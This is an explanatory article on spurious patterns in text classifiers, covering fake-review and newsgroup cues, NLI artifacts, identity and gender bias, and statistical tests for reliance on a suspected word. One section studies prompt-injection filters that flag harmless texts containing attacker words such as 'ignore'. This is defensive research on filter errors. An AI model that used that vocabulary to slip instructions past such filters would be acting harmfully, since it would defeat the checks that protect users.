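# Spurious patterns in text classifiers, and whether people can be taught to detect and correct them

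## How a text classifier can be right for the wrong reasons

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. An email filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail, and other classifiers mark comments as toxic or hotel reviews as fake. Programmers rarely write the sorting rules by hand. They collect texts that are already labelled, called training data, and run a learning algorithm that searches for the features that best predict the labels. Some of these features reflect what the label means, such as the word "dreadful" in an unfavourable review. Others only happen to occur with the label in the training data, such as the name of a person who wrote many of the texts. Researchers call these accidental associations spurious patterns. A classifier that relies on one gives correct answers on texts from the same source as its training data, but starts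 to fail on texts from elsewhere.

### One weight per word

The simplest text classifiers treat a text as a "bag of words": they ignore word order and record only how often each word occurs. A linear classifier attaches one number, a weight, to every word in its vocabulary. It multiplies each word's count by the word's weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and reads the label off the sign of the total. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, write the rule for their detector of fake hotel reviews as

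ŷ = sign(w · x + b)

where x lists the word counts of a review (scaled so that long and short reviews are comparable), w lists the weights, b is the constant and ŷ is the predicted label.

In an invented example, a classifier has a vocabulary of three words, with weights of +1.4 for "chicago", +0.5 for "luxury" and −1.1 for "bathroom", and b = 0. A positive total means "deceptive" and a negative one means "genuine". A review that mentions Chicago twice and luxury once scores 2 × 1.4 + 0.5 = 3.3, so the classifier labels it deceptive. A review that mentions Chicago once and the bathroom once scores 1.4 − 1.1 = 0.3, so it is also labelled deceptive, but only narrowly. If a real guest wrote the second review, that label is wrong because of the city's name, without which the total would be −1.1. A conflict case is a text like this one, in which a spurious pattern points to the wrong label.

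The weights come from training. A typical algorithm starts with all of them at zero, compares its predictions with the known labels, and shifts each weight a little in whichever direction reduces the error, over and over. If "chicago" occurs more often in deceptive training reviews than in genuine ones, raising its weight mends more predictions than it spoils, and so the weight climbs. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, set out the general principle, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. The algorithm looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss over the n training texts,

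(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for a mismatch between the prediction f(xᵢ) and the true label yᵢ. Nothing in this formula refers to what a word means. A name and a relevant adjective earn their weights by the same route, and where the name is the better predictor it earns more.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has no such list of weights to inspect. It represents each word by a series of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, so "Chicago" can count differently in different sentences. Developers first train it on large amounts of unlabelled text and then adjust it on labelled examples, where it can again learn accidental patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) checked ten suspected surface patterns in *UNMASK*, using a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and its variant RoBERTa on six.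 Large language models can also classify a text from a written instruction alone. They then avoid the accidental patterns in a training collection but also miss the useful ones. In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked four commercial models of 2025, among them GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5, to pick out fake hotel reviews without any help. The models were right on 55% to 67% of the reviews, half of which were fake. A plain linear classifier trained on the same collection did far better.

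### Atheism, Christianity and the word "Posting"

Two collections of texts recur in research on spurious patterns. One is 20 Newsgroups, a set of messages from internet discussion groups of the 1990s. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell the messages about atheism from those about Christianity. The classifier was a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the labels. It used single words as features but had no fixed weight for each word, so the researchers used LIME, their own method, to estimate which words drove a particular prediction. For one message, these words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the header lines that software attaches to a message.

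The word "posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of the messages that contain it belong to the Atheism group. A classifier that predicts "Atheism" whenever the word appears therefore classifies nearly all of these messages correctly, without using any content about religion. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

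To measure the effect of the spurious patterns, Ribeiro and colleagues built a second test from 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity, gathered from a web directory and from lists that people had compiled. The original classifier correctly labelled 94.0% of the 20 Newsgroups messages held out from training, but only 57.3% of the web pages, where random guessing would give 50%. They also trained a version on data from which they had removed by hand many of the features that would not generalize. That version correctly labelled 88.6% of the held-out messages and 69.0% of the web pages.

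Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by held-out accuracy would pick the original, which scores 5.4 points higher but gets about 190 more of the 1,638 web pages wrong. The held-out messages come from the same discussion groups as the training messages, with the same headers and many of the same authors. Testing on them can show that a classifier has memorised individual texts, but not that it relies on a quirk of the whole collection, because the test messages share that quirk. Every test message with "Posting" in it adds to the original classifier's score, so removing such features lowers accuracy on this test.

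Spurious patterns account for only part of the fall from 94.0% to 57.3%. The cleaned classifier also lost almost 20 points on the web pages. Some unreliable features probably survived the cleaning, but web pages also differ from newsgroup messages in length, tone and subject, so even a classifier with sensible word weights would lose some accuracy on them. The comparison between the two versions is better evidence, because both were tested on the same pages.

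### Why "chicago" gives a fake review away

The other collection is about deception. To obtain reviews that were certainly fake, Ott and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, one dollar each to write about a hotel stay that never happened. Each worker saw the name and website of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels, imagined working in its marketing department, and wrote a favourable review as though from a customer. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor, matched in length to the 400 fake ones. A later extension added unfavourable reviews. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the full set contains 1,600 reviews, with 400 genuine and 400 fake in both the favourable and unfavourable groups.

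People are poor at this task. Three students who read 160 of the favourable reviews for Ott and colleagues were right 61.9%, 56.9% and 53.1% of the time, and all three tended to believe the reviews. A linear classifier using single words reached 88.4%. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained classifiers on 80% of the full set of reviews and tested them on the remaining 20%. A linear classifier scored 86.3% and BERT scored 90.9%.

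In Ott and colleagues' best classifier, the word "chicago" had the greatest weight towards "deceptive". "Luxury", "vacation" and "my husband" were also near the top, while "bathroom", "floor", "small" and "location" counted towards "genuine". According to Lai and colleagues, a guest remembers particular places, whereas someone inventing a stay falls back on the name of the city. Qu and colleagues offer a slightly different explanation, that fake reviews tend to give the hotel's full name, including the city, as an advertisement would. Both accounts give a reason for "chicago" to appear more often in fake reviews, but there is no such explanation for "posting".

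It is harder to say whether the pattern is spurious. Ott and colleagues always tested their classifiers on hotels whose reviews had not been used in training, which seems to suggest it is not, but all of those hotels were in Chicago. Qu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Chicago reviews and tested it on 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them fake. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged reviews that are fake with the share of fakes that are flagged, fell from 0.88 in Chicago to 0.70, with an accuracy of 74.0%. Most of the new errors were missed fakes. When the classifier called a review deceptive it was right 84% of the time, but it caught only 60% of the fakes. This is what one would expect if people inventing reviews of Houston hotels write "Houston" instead of "Chicago", so the classifier misses them. But the word "chicago" cannot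 explain the whole drop, since "river" and "Michigan", which had counted as signs of a genuine review, are just as local.

When Qu and colleagues trained a classifier on the other three cities, the names of those cities were among its strongest signs of deception. Naming the city is therefore a sign of deception in those cities too, but the word "chicago" is useful only for reviews from Chicago. The researchers also gave the Chicago classifier nine extra features, each scoring how well a review fits a described habit, such as mentioning prominent place or brand names. Its accuracy in the other cities rose from 74.0% to 77.9%.

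Lai and colleagues point out that the word "Chicago" could also mislead the classifier in reviews of hotels elsewhere. A traveller reviewing a New York hotel may mention Chicago as a comparison, perhaps because the room there was larger. Real guests supply specific details like this, but a classifier trained on the Chicago reviews would treat the mention as evidence that the review is fake. Even within Chicago, the signal depends on how these particular fakes were written. Lai and colleagues concede that paid workers inventing a stay may differ from people who set out to defraud, and a fraudster who knows the city might not rely on its name at all.

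### When a pattern counts as spurious

Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious". Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way. Of the 287 papers they examined, 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails to hold on new data. In 104 papers the objection was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that relying on it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another. For example, high tides and bright nights occur together because the moon affects both. Neither causes the other, but a forecaster could safely predict one from the other.

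For anyone deciding whether to rely on a classifier, failure on new data is the complaint that matters most, and it allows a precise definition. Grunenwald and colleagues call each source of data an environment e, with its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) of texts X and labels Y. Let A = 1 mean that a text contains some feature, and let E be the set of sources on which people will use the classifier. A feature that predicts the label y in the training data is then spurious if, for some pair of sources e and e′ in E,

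Pᵉ(Y = y | A = 1) ≠ Pᵉ′(Y = y | A = 1).

The feature is better evidence for the label in some sources than in others. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) likewise explain in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data change. The comparison assumes that each label is about as common in one source as in another. If half the reviews were fake in one city and a tenth in another, the probability would shift for every word, including words that are sound evidence.

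Whether a pattern is spurious depends on which sources are in the set E. If E holds only reviews of Chicago hotels gathered in the same way, "chicago" is an odd but legitimate clue. If E also includes reviews of New York hotels, the same word with the same weight becomes spurious. Requiring a pattern to hold in every conceivable source would make every pattern spurious because, as Bell and Wang note, there is always one in which it breaks. Ravuru and Srivastava adopt a looser definition that needs only one source, under which a feature counts as spurious if the label is more or less likely in its presence than in general, P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). This definition is useful when no second source exists, but "dreadful" in an unfavourable review also meets it, so they need further filters to remove features that belong to the task.

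Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways that unstable associations arise. The label may cause the feature, as when inventing a stay leads a writer to name the city. Something else may cause both the label and the feature. This seems to be true of the prolific posters, since a person's interests determine which group they post to, and their name appears at the end of the message. Or the association may come from how someone selected the texts. The hotel data could contain an example, because Ott and colleagues discarded 1,607 TripAdvisor reviews by first-time authors, fearing that some were fake, but set no such condition for the invented reviews. Any habit of experienced reviewers would then look like a sign of honesty.

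An overall score can hide how much a classifier depends on such an association. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into 5% of the film reviews in a training set, usually Morgan Freeman into favourable reviews and Adam Sandler into unfavourable ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way labelled 75.9% of unaltered test reviews correctly. Accuracy rose to 87.0% when an inserted name matched the review's sentiment and fell to 57.4% when it suggested the opposite. Accuracy across all the test reviews was 73.9%, which gives little sign of the classifier's dependence on the names.

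### Tasks people can judge and tasks they cannot

"Posting" looks absurd as evidence of atheism, while "chicago" is only puzzling. Lai and colleagues trace the difference to two uses of machine learning. In some tasks a classifier emulates human judgement, so people supply the labels and their judgement is the standard of correctness. In others the labels come from events in the world, and the classifier may discover regularities that nobody knew. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, gives the popularity of a tweet and the effect of a medical treatment as examples of this second use. Hotel reviews also belong there, because a review is deceptive if its author never stayed at the hotel, whatever readers think of it. Lai and colleagues treat the two uses as ends of a scale, since a novice may still learn something new from a classifier that only imitates experts.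 The newsgroup task is close to the emulation end because, although its labels record where a message appeared, a reader can usually tell what the message is about.

Spurious patterns are harder to detect in discovery tasks, and Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, give a formal reason. An explanation of a prediction, such as a list of influential words, is derived from the classifier. It can therefore teach a person how the classifier behaves, but it carries no separate information about the true labels. To tell where the classifier is wrong, a person needs some idea of the true labels, which has to come from their own intuitions about the task. Readers of the newsgroup messages have many such intuitions, including the knowledge that a header line has no bearing on belief in God, but readers of hotel reviews have very few, as the students'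 scores show. When Chen and colleagues removed people's intuitions about a task in experiments, participants agreed with the predicted labels more often. The researchers regard this as support for the argument rather than a direct test of its theorems.

In an emulation task, a strange feature is an obvious warning sign, and according to Lai and colleagues, people usually assume that a classifier that outperforms humans has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the accidents of its data. But strangeness is no longer a useful warning in a discovery task, where the purpose is to outperform humans and a useful feature may look as strange as a useless one. For example, few people would guess that "floor" marks an honest review, or could readily say why it deserves more trust than "chicago".

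### What people may have to do about it

A person who works with such a classifier may have to do any of three jobs. The first is to notice the pattern, which means seeing that the classifier relies on "chicago" and judging that the pattern will not hold where the classifier will be used. The second is to override the classifier by giving a particular review a different label from the predicted one. The third is to repair the classifier by changing the training data or the features so that its later predictions improve. Chen and colleagues observe that a decision maker such as a doctor or a judge mainly wants the right answer to the case at hand, whereas a developer wants to find the errors and change the classifier.

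A person who detects a spurious pattern may still fail to correct the classifier's mistakes. Suppose someone reading held-out newsgroup messages notices that the classifier relies on the word "Posting" to predict Atheism, and reverses every prediction that rests on it. If those messages resemble the training data, about 99 in 100 of the reversals will be wrong, because the word nearly always points to the right label in that collection. Overriding well requires judging each text separately, and it helps only in conflict cases, where the pattern points to the wrong label. Researchers testing whether people can do this have to include enough conflict cases, because a random sample of held-out texts may contain hardly any.

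People correcting a classifier must decide where it will be used, though they don't have to judge individual texts. Deleting "posting" from the vocabulary loses nothing useful, but deleting "chicago" would discard real evidence about reviews of Chicago hotels while protecting honest reviews of New York ones. A feature that records whether a review names the hotel's own city could work in both places, but somebody would first have to work out why the word was predictive. The participants Lai and colleagues interviewed found that difficult even after a tutorial that trained them with worked examples.

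## Words and names that classifiers have wrongly relied on

The word "chicago" became a sign of fake reviews because of how researchers obtained the fakes. Most documented spurious patterns arose in a similar way, when people wrote, gathered or labelled texts in a way that tied a feature to a label. Anyone who knows how a pattern arose can often predict where it will fail.

### Writing habits in natural language inference

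Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The label is "entailment" if it follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to determine the label. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly in SNLI, a large collection based on photo captions, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection drawn from several genres, the classifier scored 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

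The hypotheses reveal their labels because of how crowd workers wrote them. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A quick way to write a false sentence is to negate something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), "nobody is" occurred only in contradictions. To write a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a purpose or a reason. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs.

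SNLI's instructions may have made this worse. In their example, the premise described two dogs running through a field, and the entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors". Gururangan and colleagues later found "animal" and "outdoors" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset.

The Indonesian collection *IndoNLI* (2021) supports this explanation. Lay people wrote some of its test examples, and experts wrote others under a different protocol. The three words most typical of the lay writers' contradictions were all negations, compared with one of the top three for the experts. Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes a BERT classifier, trained only on SNLI hypotheses, that was right on 72% of SNLI's own test examples and 88% of examples written by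 GPT-4. GPT-4's examples therefore seem to contain much the same patterns as the crowd workers', in a stronger form.

Classifiers given both sentences also appear to use these clues. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test examples into those that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading classifiers of the time scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of the second group may simply be harder, but the training data also contained few examples that would teach a classifier to ignore negation. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes a part of MultiNLI in which only 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples are entailments that contain a negation word.

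Another pattern in these collections is that the label is usually entailment when all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples in MultiNLI that fit this rule and 261 that break it. They generated HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the rule gives the right answer exactly half the time. In one pair that breaks the rule, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Four classifiers trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, got nearly all the entailments right but scored below 10% on most kinds of pairs that break the rule. BERT was wrong on every pair in which the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

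Later models do better on HANS but still make many errors. When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the test in 2026, their BERT classifier scored about 52%, barely more than the 50% it would get by always answering "entailment". RoBERTa, which has a similar design but had more pretraining, scored 74.5%. If RoBERTa is right on nearly all the entailments, as the older classifiers were, it still fails on about half of the conflict cases. It was unaffected by three of the contradiction patterns that BERT relied on.

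Some newer collections may contain fewer such clues. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which concerns Southeast Asian cultures, two language models with 27 billion parameters had F1 scores of 21% to 29% when they saw only the hypothesis, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. This is limited evidence, because a model could also score below chance by always answering "neutral", which is a reasonable answer when the premise is missing.

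### Identity terms in toxicity detection

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used 127,820 real comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labelled by human raters as toxic or not. Early classifiers trained on such comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

The cause was how often the word occurred in each kind of comment. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the researchers' test set were toxic. If the training comments were similar, Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

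P(toxic | "gay") = (0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The result is rough because the inputs are rounded, but it is about six times the rate for comments in general. The pattern would exist even if the raters had labelled every comment correctly, because people on those pages used the word mostly as an insult and the collection held few ordinary uses of it. "Atheist", by contrast, was no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. On a forum where gay people talk about their lives, the link between the word and toxicity would no longer hold, and the classifier would flag harmless comments.

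More pretraining has not removed this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on CivilComments, a collection of comments from news sites, and scored them separately on toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59.0% in the worst of the 16 categories. RoBERTa, which did much better than BERT on HANS, scored slightly lower in its worst category, at 55.7%. They conclude that stronger pretraining reduces reliance on word overlap but does not separate identity from toxicity. The worst category could consist of toxic comments that the classifier missed, so these scores show uneven accuracy but not necessarily false alarms.

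### Gender and names

With biographies, the pattern comes from the world as well as from the collection. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) describes the data as over 400,000 biographies from a public archive of web pages, covering 28 occupations. Nobody asked the people for their gender, so researchers infer it from "he" or "she" in the text.

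If most of the surgeons in the data are men, "he" and a man's first name are evidence that a biography belongs to a surgeon. A classifier that uses this evidence recognises a smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that such gaps followed existing gender imbalances in occupations, so a recruiter who used the classifier could worsen those imbalances. They deleted first names and pronouns from the biographies, but other words then acted as proxies for gender.

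How much a classifier relies on gender depends on what other evidence it has. Grunenwald and colleagues selected pairs of occupations, one typically male and one typically female, and arranged the training data so that nearly everyone had the typical gender for their occupation. They reversed this link completely in the test biographies. They also introduced errors into a quarter of the labels, which weakened the genuine evidence. After ordinary training, a classifier distinguishing attorneys from paralegals was right only 8.4% of the time, while one distinguishing rappers from paralegals was right 77.3% of the time. The average was 28.3% across the five pairs of occupations closest in meaning and 58.4% across the five most distant pairs. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely more on gender when the biographies describe similar work. The set-up is deliberately extreme, so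 these scores are a poor guide to how often such classifiers fail in ordinary use.

The evidence about personal names in sentiment scoring is also artificial, because Grunenwald and colleagues inserted the actors' names into the film reviews. It shows that a classifier will learn to use a name, but not how often names mislead classifiers trained on unaltered reviews. They add that a pretrained model may already associate a famous actor with good or bad films before it is trained on any labelled reviews. For an unknown name, such as that of a frequent poster in the newsgroups, the model can learn associations only from the training data.

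Product names could mislead a classifier in the same way as the names of cities and frequent posters. If most of the angry reviews in a collection are about one badly made phone, a classifier could learn to treat the phone's name as a sign of anger, and then misjudge satisfied reviews of the improved version.

### Language models that classify from an instruction

A language model that classifies texts from a written instruction may bring misleading associations from its earlier training. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, whether hospital discharge summaries showed that a patient had a given disease. For 16 diseases where gender has no diagnostic value, they changed one gender word in the input and left the clinical evidence alone. The share of answers that changed ranged from 9.7% to 53.5%, depending on the disease.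 It was highest for hypertension, and was 35.1% for diabetes.

When the answer changed within a pair, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, because the evidence was the same. Some of these changes may reflect general instability, which editing another word would also have revealed. Larger models may have the same problem. Sakib and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, in 37% of cases, changing a patient's gender or race affected whether GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first.

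The evidence on identity terms is more encouraging in hate speech detection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that differences between groups in false alarms mostly disappeared when the groups were compared on the same wording, although differences in how much hate speech the models missed remained. Before that comparison, the model GLM had false alarms on 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and on no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people came from slurs that members of the group use among themselves, and the test contains such sentences for only some groups.

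Group names seem to affect these models less than they affected the Wikipedia classifier, but offensive words still cause errors. Another model, MiniMax, wrongly labelled 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to object to it. Its written reasons described the text as quoting someone, but still counted the quoted insult against it.

### Reward models and safety filters

Developers also use classifiers to train and protect language models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and training then favours the kinds of answer that score highly. Ravuru and Srivastava searched for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompts. Heading formatting helped predict which answer people preferred in the part on factual accuracy, and a teacher-like opening helped predict it in the part on mathematics. In another part, nine of the ten strongest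 patterns involved length or formatting, and these were associated with rejected answers.

These patterns are in the data, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses them. Not all of them are clearly spurious. In the part on safety, an apologetic refusal always predicted the label. But if the prompts there ask for something harmful, a good answer should refuse, and only the apology is irrelevant.

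There is direct evidence that safety filters make mistakes. Some filters look for prompt injection, which is the hiding of instructions in a text to divert a language model from its task. Attackers often write "ignore", so a filter can learn to treat the word as an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call these false alarms "over-defense". To measure over-defense, they compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary requests, picked out words typical of attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless texts that each contain one, two or three of these words. People then checked that the texts were harmless. In a typical mistake, a filter flags a question about whether a programmer can ignore a warning in some code.

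The table gives the share of harmless texts that five filters and GPT-4o correctly let through, according to Li and Liu.

| Filter | Ordinary harmless texts | Harmless texts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% |
| Deepset | 34.1% | 5.3% |
| Fmops | 34.6% | 5.6% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.2% | 56.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 86.7% |

PromptGuard's 0.9% is the most striking number, but the filter also stopped almost three quarters of the ordinary texts, so trigger words cannot be its only problem. ProtectAIv2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, because it handled most ordinary texts correctly and lost 30 points when those words appeared.

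Li and Liu also saw that a change meant to improve the training data can strengthen a shortcut. While building their own filter, they added generated examples of attacks in formats that their collection covered poorly, such as emails and spreadsheets. The filter became better at recognising attacks, but its accuracy on the harmless texts with trigger words fell from 75.2% to 64.3%.

Newer filters still make these mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that screen requests for harmful content, using harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of them, the largest version of Qwen3Guard 20%, and the smallest version of Granite Guardian 72%. Llama Guard 4 flagged only 7%, so false alarms on this scale are avoidable. On Li and Liu's texts, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian raised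 more false alarms as the number of trigger words increased. That rise is better evidence that the filters rely on the words than a high error rate alone, which could have many causes.

### Which cues a reader could spot

A header word such as "Posting" is the easiest kind of cue to recognise, because relying on it looks absurd even in a single message. "Ignore" is a more plausible cue because attackers do use it, but a reader who understands the programmer's question can tell that the alarm is false without having any opinion about the word. The same goes for "I am a gay man". In both cases, people can judge the label for themselves and identify the cue from the classifier's mistake.

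"My husband" is one of the strongest signs of a fake hotel review, but a reader cannot tell from the reviews alone whether the pattern is spurious. People who invent a stay may add a companion to make the story convincing, in which case the pattern should hold for other fakes. Or it may be specific to these fakes, because the workers who wrote them were more often married women than the guests on TripAdvisor were. Both explanations are plausible, and deciding between them requires knowing who wrote the reviews.

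A cue can also look sensible in each text and odd only across the collection. If the premise mentions a dog and the hypothesis has a cat in its place, "cat" is a good reason to answer "contradiction". But the classifier would give the same answer without the dog, and a reader who sees one example at a time can't notice that. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that even the most predictive words in their data occur in only a small share of the hypotheses, so someone who reads a few dozen examples may never see a particular one twice.

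The hardest cues are spread over many words. When a classifier predicts entailment because "the doctor" and "the actor" appear in both sentences, the problem is the overlap rather than any single word. Length is another such cue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral. Dialect shows in spelling, grammar and vocabulary together, and a biography without names or pronouns can still suggest a gender through many small word choices.

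A list of the words most strongly tied to a label can be falsely reassuring. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words in CivilComments by their association with toxicity, and the top ten were all insults. None of the eight identity groups appeared among them, although a search for broader patterns in the same comments found terms for six of the groups. Someone who read only the top ten words would conclude that the classifier had learned what toxicity is.

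## Testing whether a classifier depends on a suspected word

A classifier may not use the words most strongly tied to a label in its training data. BERT and large language models have no word weights to look up, so researchers must infer from the predictions whether a word matters. They usually do this in four steps: list candidate features, measure how strongly each is associated with a label, check how the classifier behaves on conflict cases, and edit texts to see whether its predictions change.

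### Measuring the association

Suspected words can come from word counts, from reading the texts or from knowing how people wrote them. Suppose someone suspects the word "chicago" in a collection of 1,000 hotel reviews. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Deceptive | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "chicago" | 200 | 100 |
| Does not contain it | 300 | 400 |

The odds that a review is deceptive are 200 to 100 if it contains the word and 300 to 400 if it does not. The odds ratio compares the two:

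OR = (200 × 400) / (100 × 300) ≈ 2.67

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. A high value can still be a fluke, since a word that occurs in only three reviews, all deceptive, has an infinite odds ratio. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a statistic that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. The value of z is about 5.8 for "chicago" but only 1.7 for the word that occurs three times. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, so they set a very strict threshold to avoid chance findings. Many words still passed, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the label "neutral".

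These associations cannot show which words are spurious. Gardner and colleagues argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, even the one between "amazing" and a favourable review, because context can reverse a word's meaning. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) distinguishes words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" will be associated with favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Because the two words have similar counts, telling them apart requires knowledge of the task.

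A search for single words can also miss features that matter in combination. In Eisenstein's example, if negation appears in half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label alone, although together they determine it.

### Checking the conflict cases

The conflict cases in the invented collection are the 100 genuine reviews that contain "chicago". Suppose the classifier wrongly calls 30 of them (30%) deceptive, but only 40 of the 400 genuine reviews without the word (10%). We would expect this gap if the classifier relied on "chicago", but reviews that name the city may also be shorter or sound more like advertisements, and the classifier could be relying on those features instead.

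The result can depend on which conflict cases are used. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested a large version of RoBERTa on sentence pairs in which the hypothesis repeats the premise's words but does not follow from it. The model was right on 56.2% of such pairs in HANS and on 93.6% of high-overlap pairs from MNLI. Many HANS pairs also require understanding passive sentences or words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so errors on HANS may come partly from unfamiliar grammar rather than from reliance on overlap.

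### Editing the word out

A counterfactual edit removes or adds the suspected feature without changing the correct label. In the invented example, someone replaces "Chicago" with "the city" in ten reviews and records the classifier's probability that each one is deceptive.

| Review | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
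| After | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The average falls from 0.68 to 0.56. If the classifier labels everything above 0.5 as deceptive, three labels change. Each review is compared with itself, so differences between reviews cannot explain the result. A paired t-test, which divides the average change by its standard error, gives about −4.8, so the result is also unlikely to be due to chance.

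The odds ratio gives an indication of how large the drop could be. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) analyses an ideal classifier that has learned the training probabilities exactly. The analysis assumes that the suspected feature is unrelated to the rest of the relevant content among texts with the same label. Under these assumptions, removing the word divides the predicted odds by the odds ratio. Review 4 starts with a probability of 0.73, or odds of 2.7. Dividing by the odds ratio of 2.67 gives odds of about 1, or a probability of 0.50.

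Real data rarely meet the second assumption. If reviews that mention Chicago also tend to contain "luxury" and "vacation", a classifier can rely on those words instead, and removing "Chicago" may change its predictions very little.

Removing a word is informative only if the correct label stays the same. Joshi and colleagues contrast a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a contradiction. Deleting the name should not affect the prediction, but deleting "not" may change the correct label, so even a perfect classifier should then change its answer. Testing for over-reliance on "not" requires either rewording the sentence so that it still contradicts the premise or returning to conflict cases.

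### How UNMASK automates the procedure

Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to carry out all four steps without human annotation. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 5,000 MNLI examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it proposed up to five superficial patterns, each written as a one-line code rule that is true or false for any example. For example, one rule is true when the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that each rule matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. Of the 625 proposed rules, 172 distinct, working ones remained.

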